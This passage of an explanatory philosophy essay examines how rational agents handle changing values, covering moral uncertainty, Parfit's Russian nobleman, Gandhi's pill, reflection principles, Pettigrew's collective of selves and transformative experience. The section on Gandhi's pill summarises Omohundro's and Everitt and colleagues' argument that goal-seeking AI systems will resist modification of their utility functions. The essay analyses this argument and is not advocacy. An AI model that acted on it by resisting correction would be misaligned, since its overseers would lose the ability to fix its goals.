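Introducing degrees of goodness does not avoid the contradiction on its own. Lewis also considered a version in which desire equals the expected goodness of *A*, using the unconditional probabilities that *A* is good to each degree, and argued against it in the same way. Broome avoids the contradiction by conditioning on *A*, but gives up the idea that each desire corresponds to belief in a proposition of the form "*A* is good to degree *g*". Another of Lewis's proofs, about conditional sentences, shows that no fixed proposition can have a probability that always matches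 the conditional probability, except in trivial cases. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, argues that even Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

### Credences over moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty use a version of Broome's idea. An agent spreads her credence, or probability, over several moral theories and chooses the option with the highest expected value across them:

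$$Des(A)=\sum_T P(T\mid A)\,u_T(A)$$

where $u_T(A)$ is the value of *A* according to theory *T*. If choosing *A* tells her nothing about which theory is true, she can use her unconditional credence in each.

Suppose the voter takes two theories seriously. On the merit theory, a department should care mainly about the quality of its philosophy. On the community theory, how its members treat one another matters much more. She has a credence of 0.8 in the merit theory. As with adaptive utility, she has to choose a common scale for measuring value under both theories.

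| | Merit theory (0.8) | Community theory (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meane | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Neiss | 8 | 9 | 8.2 |

She should vote for Meane. Before voting, she imagines a friendly department that appoints a brilliant bully. Its philosophy improves, but the appointment strikes her as a bad one. She thinks she would have this intuition with probability 0.8 if the community theory were true and 0.4 if the merit theory were. Her credence in the community theory rises to

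$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.4}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Meane now has an expected value of about 7.3 and Neiss about 8.3, so she should vote for Neiss.

If the imagined appointment had not struck her as bad, her credence in the community theory would have fallen to 1/13 and Meane's expected value would have risen to about 9.4. Meane's two possible values, weighted by the probabilities of the two reactions (0.48 and 0.52), average 8.4, which was his expected value before she imagined the appointment. The voter therefore meets the martingale condition for value that London and Mohseni assumed in 2025, and their argument that reflection is worthwhile applies to her. Considering the case before she votes raises the expected value of her choice from 8.4 to 8.88.

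Lewis's proof doesn't undermine this method, because the voter averages over theories instead of matching each desire to one proposition about goodness. If her colleague's remark made Meane's appointment evidence for one of the theories, she would use her credences in the theories given that appointment. The four values in the table stay fixed, as in every earlier case. But the theories imply these values once she has put the theories on a common scale, and she can update her credence in each theory by ordinary conditioning.

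An argument can also change the voter's credences, though its effect is harder to describe as conditioning. Suppose someone proves to her that the merit theory would require the department to appoint a candidate who will drive away half its students. An ideally rational agent would already know everything the theory implies, and so would learn nothing from the proof. The voter can update on the proof only if she was uncertain about the implication beforehand, and the usual axioms of probability don't allow uncertainty about logical truths.

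### What makes an intuition evidence

The voter's update depended on her likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4. The community theory implies that appointing the bully is bad, but not that it will seem bad to her. To set those likelihoods, she also needs some probability that her intuitions about such cases respond to what matters.

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they do. If they do, she would certainly have the intuition under the community theory, and would have it with probability 0.2 under the merit theory. If they don't, her upbringing and temperament would produce it with probability 0.6 under either theory. Averaging the two cases gives the 0.8 for the community theory and the 0.4 for the merit theory.

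Her confidence in her intuitions also changes. The probability that they respond to what matters falls from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5\times(0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.2)}{0.48}=0.375$$

The voter's trust in herself falls because the intuition went against the theory she thought more likely. Someone who began with more confidence in the community theory could have had the same intuition and come to trust herself more. The voter can therefore use evidence to revise her view of her own reliability, but only by comparing it with other opinions about value she already holds.

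The voter has a particular reason to doubt her intuition, because Neiss is her old friend. If she decides that friendship would have made her equally likely to dislike bullies whichever theory is true, the intuition isn't evidence for either one. Her credences return to 0.8 and 0.2, and she should vote for Meane after all. She can discount the intuition in this way without showing that it is false.

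She might look for support from other people. If ten colleagues had the same intuition independently, and each was twice as likely to have it if the community theory were true than if it were false, her credence in that theory would rise from 0.2 to about 0.996. If they all got the intuition from the same teacher, so that either all or none of them would have it, their agreement would count as one intuition and raise her credence only to 1/3. Agreement is strong evidence only if she has some reason to think that people reached it independently and that they share a sensitivity to value rather than a bias.

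A voter could avoid these questions by lowering the weight of any theory whose verdicts she disliked. The arithmetic might look the same, but McAlinn and Takanashi's 2026 result about loss-based updating suggests a reason not to call the new weights beliefs, since disliking a verdict doesn't give her a likelihood.

As with the inspector's regret, the likelihoods are easier to defend if the theories are about the voter herself. If "the community theory is true" means that she would endorse it after long reflection, a psychologist could test how well early reactions predict later ones. But then a voter who would endorse cruelty after long reflection could learn only that cruelty is good by her own standard. If the theories are instead about what matters regardless of what she would endorse, psychologists can't test the likelihoods this way.

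Even a voter who knew which theory was true would need some reason to act on it. A second voter could start with the same table and credences, agree that Meane has the higher expected value, and still vote for Neiss because he enjoys Neiss's company. He has made no mistake about probabilities, and he may share all the first voter's beliefs about what is good. A Humean will say that he lacks the first voter's desire to do whatever turns out to be best, which Lewis could call a cold desire, while an anti-Humean will say that he is irrational because anyone with those beliefs ought to have that desire.

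## Foreseen changes of value: the Russian nobleman and the pill

A person can care about something now and expect to stop caring later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it, and to regard the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self".

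Suppose that, by the nobleman's present values, keeping the land has a utility of 0, giving it away has a utility of 10 if the gift helps the peasants, and giving it away has a utility of −10 if moneylenders seize the land and leave the peasants worse off. He thinks there is a 0.7 chance that his ideals will have faded by the time he inherits. There is also a 0.2 chance that moneylenders would seize the land. Before he inherits, he will learn whether they would.

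| What he does now | Expected utility by his present values |
|---|---|
| Signs nothing | 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 |
| Signs a document that nobody can revoke | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Signs, and his wife will revoke it only if the gift would do harm | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

Signing an irrevocable document is better than signing nothing unless he is more than 75 per cent sure of keeping his ideals. But the promise he asks for requires his wife to refuse whatever his reason for changing his mind, which loses him 2 units. For him to get the 8, she would have to tell learning from a change of value, by judging whether he had learned something about the moneylenders or had just stopped caring about the peasants.

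Parfit asked whether the promise still binds the wife once the nobleman is middle-aged. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Parfit suggested that the wife could still consider herself bound if she thought of the young man as her husband's earlier self, who no longer exists and so can't release her.

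Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the two selves are that separate, the young man had no right to give away land that would belong to the later one. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And a man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories and character traits, so he may keep some of his right to release her from the promise.

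Beck's objection concerns what the young man is entitled to do, but it also shows that the later man's utilities are missing from the table used in the calculation. The young man treats him as he would an unreliable steward who may do the wrong thing with the land.

### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, illustrated the same reasoning with a thought experiment about a pill. In the version in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that taking it would lead him to kill people, which he now regards as bad. Suppose he has three options for tomorrow.

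| Tomorrow's act | Utility by his present values | Utility by the values the pill would give him |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a clinic | 10 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Kill someone | −100 | 10 |

If the nobleman refuses the pill, he will work at the clinic, and if he takes it, he will kill someone. By his present values, taking the pill is 110 units worse than refusing it.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all goal-seeking systems will protect their utility functions from modification for this kind of reason. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, summarise his argument, a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions share it. The mathematics takes one line. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *v* any other. Let $a_u$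 be the option with the highest expected *u*, and $a_v$ the option with the highest expected *v*. Then

$$E[u(a_u)]\ \ge\ E[u(a_v)]$$

because no option has a higher expected *u* than $a_u$. If the future self will receive evidence before choosing, the inequality holds for each piece of evidence she might get, so it also holds on average. The two sides are equal if both functions would lead to equally good choices by the standard of *u*, so she has no reason to resist a change that would never affect what she does.

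Arbital distinguishes between wanting to keep one's preferences and succeeding in keeping them. An agent will want to keep them if she chooses actions by their consequences and understands how a change in herself would affect the world. To succeed, she must also either be able to improve herself without accidentally altering her preferences or be cautious enough not to attempt self-improvement.

The argument gives an agent reason to keep bad aims as well as good ones. If Gandhi took the pill, he would afterwards refuse an antidote because, by his new values, it would lower his utility from 10 to 0.

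### When he should take it

The inequality compares two future selves who have the same options and beliefs but different wants. If taking the pill changes anything else, Gandhi may have reason to accept it. Suppose a donor will fund a hospital ward if he takes the pill, and the lives it would save are worth 150 to him. By his present values, taking the pill is then worth −100 + 150 = 50, compared with 10 for refusing, so he should take it even though he expects to become a murderer. Any benefit worth more than 110 would be enough. If he thinks that killing someone is far worse than letting several people die, the −100 should be a much lower number, and the benefit has to be correspondingly larger.

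If the ward were worth only 60, he should refuse, unless he could first arrange for his friends to lock him in his house. He would then stay at home regardless of what he wanted, and taking the pill would be worth 60. The nobleman's document similarly limits what he can do after losing his ideals, which makes the loss less harmful but doesn't prevent it.

Other people may also respond to what an agent wants. Suppose a blackmailer would threaten to burn down the clinic only if he expected Gandhi to pay. If Gandhi took a different pill that made him hate paying blackmailers more than losing the clinic, and the blackmailer knew this, he would make no threat, and Gandhi would keep both the clinic and his money. Changing his values would therefore serve his present values better than keeping them would.

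On the forum LessWrong, the user erratio asks what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. If Gandhi only wanted to minimize deaths, he would kill the researcher without taking the pill. The pill would help him only if he couldn't bring himself to act on his utilities, and the inequality assumes that he could.

### Comparing new evidence with new utilities

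Good proved that an agent can expect to gain from free evidence, as judged by her present utilities. She has no such reason to expect a gain from new utilities, since the inequality shows that, if nothing else changes, she can at best break even. This seems to explain why people should be open to changing their beliefs but not their final values.

But a change of belief can be as arbitrary as the change of value the pill causes. Suppose a different pill would make the walker certain of dry weather, whatever the sky was like. She would then leave her umbrella at home. By her present probabilities, leaving it has an expected utility of 4 and carrying it has 5, so she should refuse the pill. In general, she can't expect to gain by choosing with probabilities unrelated to the facts. The forecast was worth hearing because the forecaster's announcements varied with the weather.

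The important difference between changes is therefore whether they track something the agent cares about. A person who has never eaten a banana can expect to gain by tasting one, because her reaction depends on how much she likes bananas. If some experience varied in the same way with what is worth wanting for its own sake, and the nobleman cared about getting that right, he could expect to gain from it too. Omohundro's argument gives him a reason to resist changes that he doesn't regard as evidence of this kind, but it doesn't establish whether any such evidence exists.

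The argument must also assume that an agent should evaluate the future by her present values. Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument and concluded that an agent's power to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and evaluates the future by its current utility function. An agent who instead evaluated each future by the utilities she would have in it would welcome any pill that made her easy to satisfy, and would most prefer one that made her assign enormous utility to whatever was going to happen anyway. This is a strong reason not to evaluate futures by later utilities alone, but it leaves open whether those utilities should have some weight.

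Parfit argued that, where values rest on a view of what is worth wanting, a rational person has to give priority to the ones he now accepts. He discussed Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The young man could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and preserve the option of a respectable middle age. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, Parfit said, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit compared this to belief. A person can admit that he may later stop believing something, but while he believes it, he has to regard it as true.

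The young nobleman might expect to grow wiser. Parfit answered that if he can predict a particular change of mind and thinks his later view will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. This answer doesn't cover someone who expects to grow wiser but can't predict how his views will change. Such a person has good reason to keep his options open, whereas the nobleman has a reason to sign only because he is confident that any loss of his ideals would be a corruption. Parfit thought that people also become less wise, and mentioned poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

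### Reflection principles

Philosophers have tried to state exactly when an agent should defer to her later self. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for beliefs, which the encyclopedia article *Bas van Fraassen* gives in full. On the supposition that her probability for *A* will be *r* at some later time, an agent's present probability for *A* must also be *r*:

$$P_0(A\mid P_1(A)=r)=r$$

The walker obeys this reflection principle. Her probability for rain is now 0.6, but conditional on the forecast raising it to 0.9, it is 0.9. Averaging both sides of the equation over the possible values of *r* gives the martingale condition.

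Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the walker expects her probability for rain to drop from 0.6 to 0.3 by tonight, although she will get no evidence. A bookmaker who knew this could sell her a bet that pays £10 if it rains for £6 now and buy it back for £3 tonight. She would lose £3 whatever the weather.

A man on his way to a party may be sure that after five drinks he will feel certain he can drive home safely. The principle requires him to be certain of it now, which is absurd. A bookmaker could exploit the difference between his sober and drunken opinions, but the man should respond by giving someone else his car keys, not by adopting the drunken opinion in advance. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledged that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair him. According to Green and Hitchcock's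 *Reflections on reflection* (1994), van Fraassen thinks that someone who states a probability is making a commitment rather than describing her state of mind. On this view, a person who says that rain is 60 per cent likely but expects to change her mind tonight for no reason is like someone who makes a promise she expects to break. The drinker is more like the nobleman, who expects to abandon his ideals and takes precautions.

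Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, thought that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He proposed a version of this maxim for desires, called Desire Reflection. Williams (2009), in *Regrets?*, states it as requiring that an agent's desire for something match the desire she expects to have for it later.

Suppose a woman must decide whether to rent or buy a flat, and thinks there is an even chance that her firm will move to another city. If it moves, renting will be worth 4 to her and buying 1. If it stays, renting will be worth 7 and buying 6. Her expected later desire is therefore 5.5 for renting and 3.5 for buying. These are also the values she gives the two options today, so she satisfies Desire Reflection. She can foresee that she will prefer renting whether or not the firm moves, and she already prefers it now.

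An agent who uses Jeffrey's measure can violate the principle when her choice is evidence about the state of the world. Suppose, in the two-box case, that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about whether the woman will take only the opaque box, and that she will see inside it before she chooses.

| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Her desire now, by Jeffrey's measure | £990,000 | £11,000 |
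| Her desire later, if she sees the million | £1,000,000 | £1,001,000 |
| Her desire later, if she sees an empty box | £0 | £1,000 |

She now wants to take only the opaque box, although she knows that she will want both boxes, whatever she sees. Arntzenius considers this an objection to evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's measure, and argues that standard causal decision theory doesn't violate the principle. If she thinks there is an even chance that the million is there, the causal value of taking only the opaque box is £500,000 and that of taking both is £501,000, which are also the averages of the values she will give these options later.

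*Desire Reflection*, by Schwarz, gives a conditional version of the principle, which says that if she supposes she will later desire *A* to degree *x*, her desire for *A* under that supposition must be *x*. Schwarz sketches a proof that this follows from van Fraassen's principle if her later attitudes are the rational response to new information. The woman satisfies this version even by Jeffrey's measure. Supposing that she will see the million, she already prefers taking both boxes by £1,000. The averages differ from her present desires because she thinks the million is very likely if she takes one box and very unlikely if she takes both. So the example gives her a reason to reject Jeffrey's measure only if she should care about the average.

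Neither version of Desire Reflection applies to the nobleman. Arntzenius says in a note to *No Regrets* that the principle doesn't forbid foreseeable changes of taste, and Joyce (2009) formulates a weak version for desires that change only because the agent conditions on evidence. Without some such restriction, the principle would absurdly require Gandhi to start approving of murder this morning if he knew that someone was going to force the pill on him tonight.

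### Pettigrew's collective of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that foreseen values should count even when they aren't the product of evidence. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes decisions, such as whether to emigrate, in which a person's present values favour one option and the values he would come to have favour the other. He argues that a person facing such a decision should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In a summary for the University of Bristol, he proposes to combine their utility functions by a weighted average:

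$$U(o)=\sum_t w_t\,u_t(o)$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function of the self at time *t*, and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The nobleman's decision might take this form if he was proud of the family estate as a boy and will enjoy owning it in middle age.

| | Boy | Young man | Middle-aged man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Keep it | 8 | 0 | 9 |

With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, giving the land away scores 5.8 and keeping it scores 4.4. If a weight of 0.2 is moved from the young man to the middle-aged man, the scores become 4.2 and 6.2, and the nobleman should not sign. Pettigrew recognises how much depends on the weights and spends most of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* on how to set them.

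The three selves' utilities must also be measured on a common scale. If we double the middle-aged man's figures, the first set of weights gives scores of 6.6 and 8, so the nobleman should keep the land. The pill makes this problem worse. Suppose only selves who will exist count. If Gandhi refuses the pill, his present and later selves both value the result at 10. If he takes it, his present self values the result at −100 and his later self at 10, so he should refuse as long as his present self has any weight. But if the pill made him want to kill so intensely that a murder was worth 1,000 to his later self, he should take it whenever that self had more than a tenth of the weight. Pettigrew could avoid this by limiting how intense a self's utilities may be or by giving less weight to selves with terrible values, but he would need a reason beyond the present self's disapproval.

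Pettigrew supports averaging by comparing it to combining climate scientists' judgements to predict sea levels. The scientists are estimating the same quantity, so averaging their estimates may cancel out their errors. The young man and the middle-aged man aren't estimating the same quantity unless there is a fact about how much the land reform matters. If there is such a fact, the nobleman should give more weight to whichever self is more likely to be right about it, and he thinks that is the young man.

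Counting past selves creates a further difficulty. Parfit wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 until he was 24, and wanted it whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. He said most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. Someone who shares this doubt can give past selves no weight, but if they count future desires, they have to explain why past ones don't count.

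Parfit also argued that a theory which is neutral between a person's selves but not between different people is an indefensible middle position. If a young man thinks it arrogant to assume that his present values are the right ones, he has a reason to consider the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, including the peasants, and not just those of his older self. Pettigrew, whose collective includes only the selves of one person, can reply that these selves share a single life and have to carry out one another's plans, which gives them claims on one another that strangers lack. Parfit allowed that the connections between selves can weaken over time. If the nobleman's claims on his later self depend on those connections, they are weakest in the case he fears, in which he becomes a man with quite different ideals.

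Pettigrew doesn't think it is enough that a person will approve of a decision afterwards. In a later paper on nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without restricting them, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may endorse a nudge only because it changed their values. Gandhi, likewise, would approve of having taken the pill only because it had changed his values.

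## Learning what to value: parenthood and music

Many parents say that having a child changed what they care about, and they approve of the change. Parents often describe it as a discovery, and few people would call it a corruption. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a woman can't know what parenthood will be worth to her until she has a child. Paul also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that having a child may change the standard by which the woman judges parenthood.

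### A missing utility

Paul considers a person who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her. Paul compares this person to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she still learns something when she first sees red. Beforehand, she can't tell whether the sight will delight or terrify her, so Paul concludes that she can't rationally assign it a utility.

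Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and she thinks that having a first child is one. A prospective parent who has no utility for one of the outcomes can't calculate an expected utility. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help her either. The maximin rule, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which she can't identify without utilities. Paul concludes that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. She doesn't conclude that they should avoid having children, or that they can't have other good reasons to, such as wanting an heir.

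An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person deeply, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that such an experience need not teach her anything new. Gandhi's pill, for example, would change his values without teaching him anything. Most people who try Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time learn how much they like it, but their values stay the same. Paul thinks that parenthood usually both teaches people something new and changes their values.

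### Testimony and statistics

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that nobody can know in advance what an epistemically transformative experience is like, but argue that people can still estimate its value. People who have never been tortured have good reason to think they would hate it. In another example, Mary hears about a fairground closet that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free, so she should go in. People can also learn from how others behave and from similar experiences of their own. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some idea how much he would value being a parent.

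Dougherty and colleagues also object that Paul's argument rules out too much. A first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so if Paul were right, nobody could use decision theory to decide whether to go on one.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, treats the missing utility as one more fact about the world to be uncertain about, much as Cyert and DeGroot did with their prior over tastes. Suppose a woman values a childless life at 5 and thinks that parenthood would be worth either 8 or 1 to her. In Pettigrew's example, 70 per cent of people in a large random survey give parenthood a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. If she uses these figures as her probabilities, parenthood has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so she should have a child. If she then learns that only 40 per cent of people with her temperament gave it a high utility, its expected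 utility falls to 3.8, which is less than 5, so she should remain childless.

Paul objects that someone who chooses this way has to ignore her own feelings. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but decides to have one because the statistics favour it. Dougherty and colleagues don't find this strange, since Anne has changed her mind in response to evidence about what would satisfy her own preferences. Pettigrew adds that a person who consults a survey in this way is using it to learn about herself, not deferring to the majority. She would stop relying on the answers if she found that the respondents' tastes differed drastically from hers in everything else. This seems a good reply to the charge that her choice isn't her own.

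The available statistics are harder to use than the survey in the example. Many of the studies Paul cites, from 1989 to 2013, found that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than people who never had children, and that parents of grown children were about as satisfied as people who never had children. Others found more favourable results, at least for fathers. Paul thinks a woman who relied on the balance of this evidence would have to remain childless, however much she wanted a child.

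But averages like these don't show what would happen to a given person if she chose differently. Suppose half the population would have a satisfaction of 7 with children and 5 without, and the other half the reverse. If everyone chooses correctly, parents and non-parents both average 7, even though each person is 2 points better off than if she had chosen differently. Someone looking only at the averages would think the decision made no difference. In this population, a woman's inclination would be better evidence than the survey, even if she had no idea what parenthood was like.

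The reliability of such inclinations is an empirical question. Villiger's (2024) review of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that imagination fails especially badly in transformative cases, though people may be poor at predicting both.

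Dougherty and colleagues concede that a prospective parent's evidence may be too sparse or confusing to support exact probabilities. If the woman can say only that her chance of a high utility is somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent, the expected utility of parenthood lies between 3.8 and 5.9. That range includes the 5 she assigns to a childless life, so the calculation doesn't determine which option is better. They point out that uncertain evidence about familiar outcomes can create the same problem.

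Paul has proposed that people choose instead by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whether good or bad. Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this. If the unknown value of being a parent could outweigh every other consideration, as Paul maintains, it could also outweigh the value of the discovery. The proposal also gives no guidance to someone who must choose between two new lives.

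### When the child changes the standard

From the survey, the woman learns how respondents value parenthood now that they are parents. Suppose she now values a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but becoming a parent would change her values, and other people's, so that they rated the two at 2 and 9. Most parents would then report being glad they had children, as they would if they had kept their old values and discovered that having children satisfies them. Their gladness is equally likely on both hypotheses, so it doesn't support one over the other. Paul acknowledges in a note that parenthood may change a person's preferences in this way, and says there is sociological evidence that it does.

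The difference between learning a value and changing one matters before the child is born. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will later value parenthood at 9 and a 10 per cent chance that she will value it at 1. If she expects to learn a value, the martingale condition requires her to value parenthood at 8.2 today, but if she expects to change one, she can keep valuing it at 4.

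A contributor to the discussion *Transformative experiences* (2015) says that looking after nieces or babysitting can't prepare anyone for parenthood, because what transforms people is their attachment to their child, which depends partly on what that child is like. Before conceiving, a woman may not mind which of many possible children she has. Once she has a daughter, she would refuse to exchange her for another child who was just as healthy and cheerful. She hasn't discovered that her daughter is better than the other child, so this preference looks like a new value rather than new information about a value she already had.

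She could take the new value into account by giving weight to her later self's utilities, as in Pettigrew's collective of selves. She might set the weights by asking which values she would rather have, but Pettigrew warns that these higher-order preferences can change too. Someone who thinks it better to care most about friends may, after adopting a child, think it better to care most about family.

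### Constant tastes and growing skill

People who come to love classical music often take years to do so. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) tried to explain this without any change of taste, proposing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds up skill, which makes later listening more rewarding.

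The model has three parts:

$$U=U(M,Z)$$
$$M_j=M(t_j,S_j)$$
$$S_j=h(M_{j-1},M_{j-2},\ldots,E_j)$$

Here *U* is a utility function that never changes, *M* is the amount of music appreciation a person produces and enjoys, and *Z* is everything else she enjoys. Her appreciation in period *j* depends on the hours she listens, $t_j$, and her skill, $S_j$. Her skill depends on her past appreciation and her education, $E_j$.

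Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week, her utility is √*M* + √*Z*, and her appreciation is her hours of listening multiplied by her skill. Each hour she spends on something else adds 1 to *Z*. If she chooses the best division of her time each week without planning ahead, her listening grows with her skill:

| Skill | Hours of music | Appreciation | Hours needed for one unit of appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
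| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |

Music has become cheaper for her, in the sense that she gets more out of each hour. If she does plan ahead, she will also count today's listening as an investment. Stigler and Becker derive the cost of a unit of appreciation as

$$\pi_j=\frac{w}{MP_j}-A_j$$

where *w* is the value of an hour of her time, $MP_j$ is the appreciation she gets from one more hour, and $A_j$ is the value of the time it saves her later. If an hour is worth £12 to her and produces 2 units, each unit costs £6. If each unit also saves her £1 of time in future, the cost is £5. A beginner can therefore have a reason to listen to music she doesn't yet much enjoy, and the reason weakens as she gets older and has fewer years in which to use the skill.

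It is hard to say what could refute this, because the model can accommodate people who listen more as they gain skill, people who listen less, and addicts. If her utility were −1/*M* − 1/*Z*, the same growth in skill would reduce her listening from about 6.7 hours to 3.3, because she would soon have as much appreciation as she wanted. Stigler and Becker use the reverse of this pattern to explain heroin addiction. Each use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he takes more of the drug and gets less euphoria from it.

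Stigler and Becker said that their hypothesis couldn't be proved directly and asked economists to judge it by its usefulness. Combined with further assumptions, it makes predictions. In their model, exposure to a beneficial good is more likely to increase its use if demand responds strongly to price, while exposure to a harmful good is more likely to increase its use if demand doesn't. A tax should therefore reduce concert-going among keen listeners by much more than it reduces heroin use among addicts. If keen listeners barely reacted to ticket prices, that would count against the model.

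Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that tastes were constant. In the example, the woman's utility from *t* hours of music is √*S* × √*t*. An economist who didn't know about music skill could say that she cares about hours of listening, and that the weight she gives them has grown from 0.5 to 2. Both descriptions imply the same choices at every price. A critic at Mises Daily complains that the constant tastes are hypothesised but never visible. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers would need to measure skill independently, for example by testing whether listeners recognise a theme when it returns. If two people had the same skill, education, income and prices but listened for very different amounts of time, a defender of constant tastes would have to find some other difference between them or accept that their tastes differ.

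The planning version also assumes the beginner knows how much she would value 32 units of appreciation when she has never had more than half a unit. Paul would say she can't know this.

### Acting on a value half understood

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) distinguishes two ways of making progress with respect to value. A self-cultivator acquires skills, habits or beliefs that serve values she already has, as Stigler and Becker's listener does. An aspirant acquires new values through her own efforts. Callard argues that aspiration is neither a form of self-cultivation nor a change that merely happens to a person.

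Callard's aspiring music student wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet. She can tell she is missing something in it but can't say what. Callard calls her reason for studying proleptic, meaning it anticipates a value she can't yet fully appreciate. Suppose the student promises herself a good dinner after every concert she sits through. Someone who went only for the dinner would be happy to sleep through the music, but the student would give up the dinners if they distracted her from it, because she regards her present motive as a temporary help.

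Callard describes parenthood in a similar way. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of that name, Thomason explains that on this account prospective parents spend time with children, imagine having their own and try to learn about parenthood, and that the decision is one step in a longer process. This makes Paul's sharp line between before and after parenthood less plausible, although the early steps give only partial evidence about the later ones.

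It is hard to explain what moves the aspirant. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's students respect music only intellectually and have no desire to pursue it, and that a proleptic reason just joins a reason the student has to one she lacks. But if the student does want to become a music lover, a critic can say that she is serving that desire, which would make her a self-cultivator after all.

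She also needs a way to tell whether she has come to appreciate a value or has just got used to something. Suppose she gives equal probability to the hypotheses that a difficult symphony is worth loving and that it isn't. People grow fond of most things they hear often, so she thinks that after a hundred hearings she would like it with probability 0.9 if it is worth loving and 0.8 if it isn't. Liking it would then raise her probability that it is worth loving only from 0.5 to about 0.53. She would have better evidence if she could now hear how the parts of the symphony fit together and a jingle she had heard just as often still bored her.

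### Reasons for revising an end

Other philosophers have described how people can revise their ends by reasoning. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that people should judge an end by the means it requires and the consequences of achieving it. He used Charles Lamb's comic story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses to get more of it. Nobody who considered the loss of the houses would get pork that way. Similarly, a woman who wants to be a concert pianist may find that she loses most of her friendships because of practice and that performing makes her miserable, and so give up the ambition. She needs other values to judge these results as bad. Dewey accepted this, and thought that she could test those values in the same way when they caused trouble.

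Elijah Millgram, in *Practical Induction* (1997), argued that people learn what matters by generalising from experience. Someone who has enjoyed three string quartets may conclude that chamber music is worth hearing. If she began by treating every success rate as equally likely, her probability of enjoying the next quartet is now 4/5. Millgram's account is the closest of these to ordinary Bayesian learning. But it assumes that her enjoyment is a sign of value, and the inspector couldn't justify the same assumption about her regret. It also requires her taste to stay the same while she gathers the evidence. If the first quartet changed her taste, her reactions to the next two don't measure the same thing as her reaction to the first.

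Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) deals with ends that conflict or are too vague to act on. A new mother, for example, wants to be a good parent and also to keep up her music. She might make both ends more specific by deciding to play for her daughter every evening and to take a break from her orchestra until the child starts school. London and Mohseni's arborist also made an end more specific when she realised that she wanted only the seeds of the orange. Richardson thought such revisions are reasonable if they make a person's ends fit together and support one another. But several sets of ends may fit together equally well, and a cruel person's ends can fit together too.

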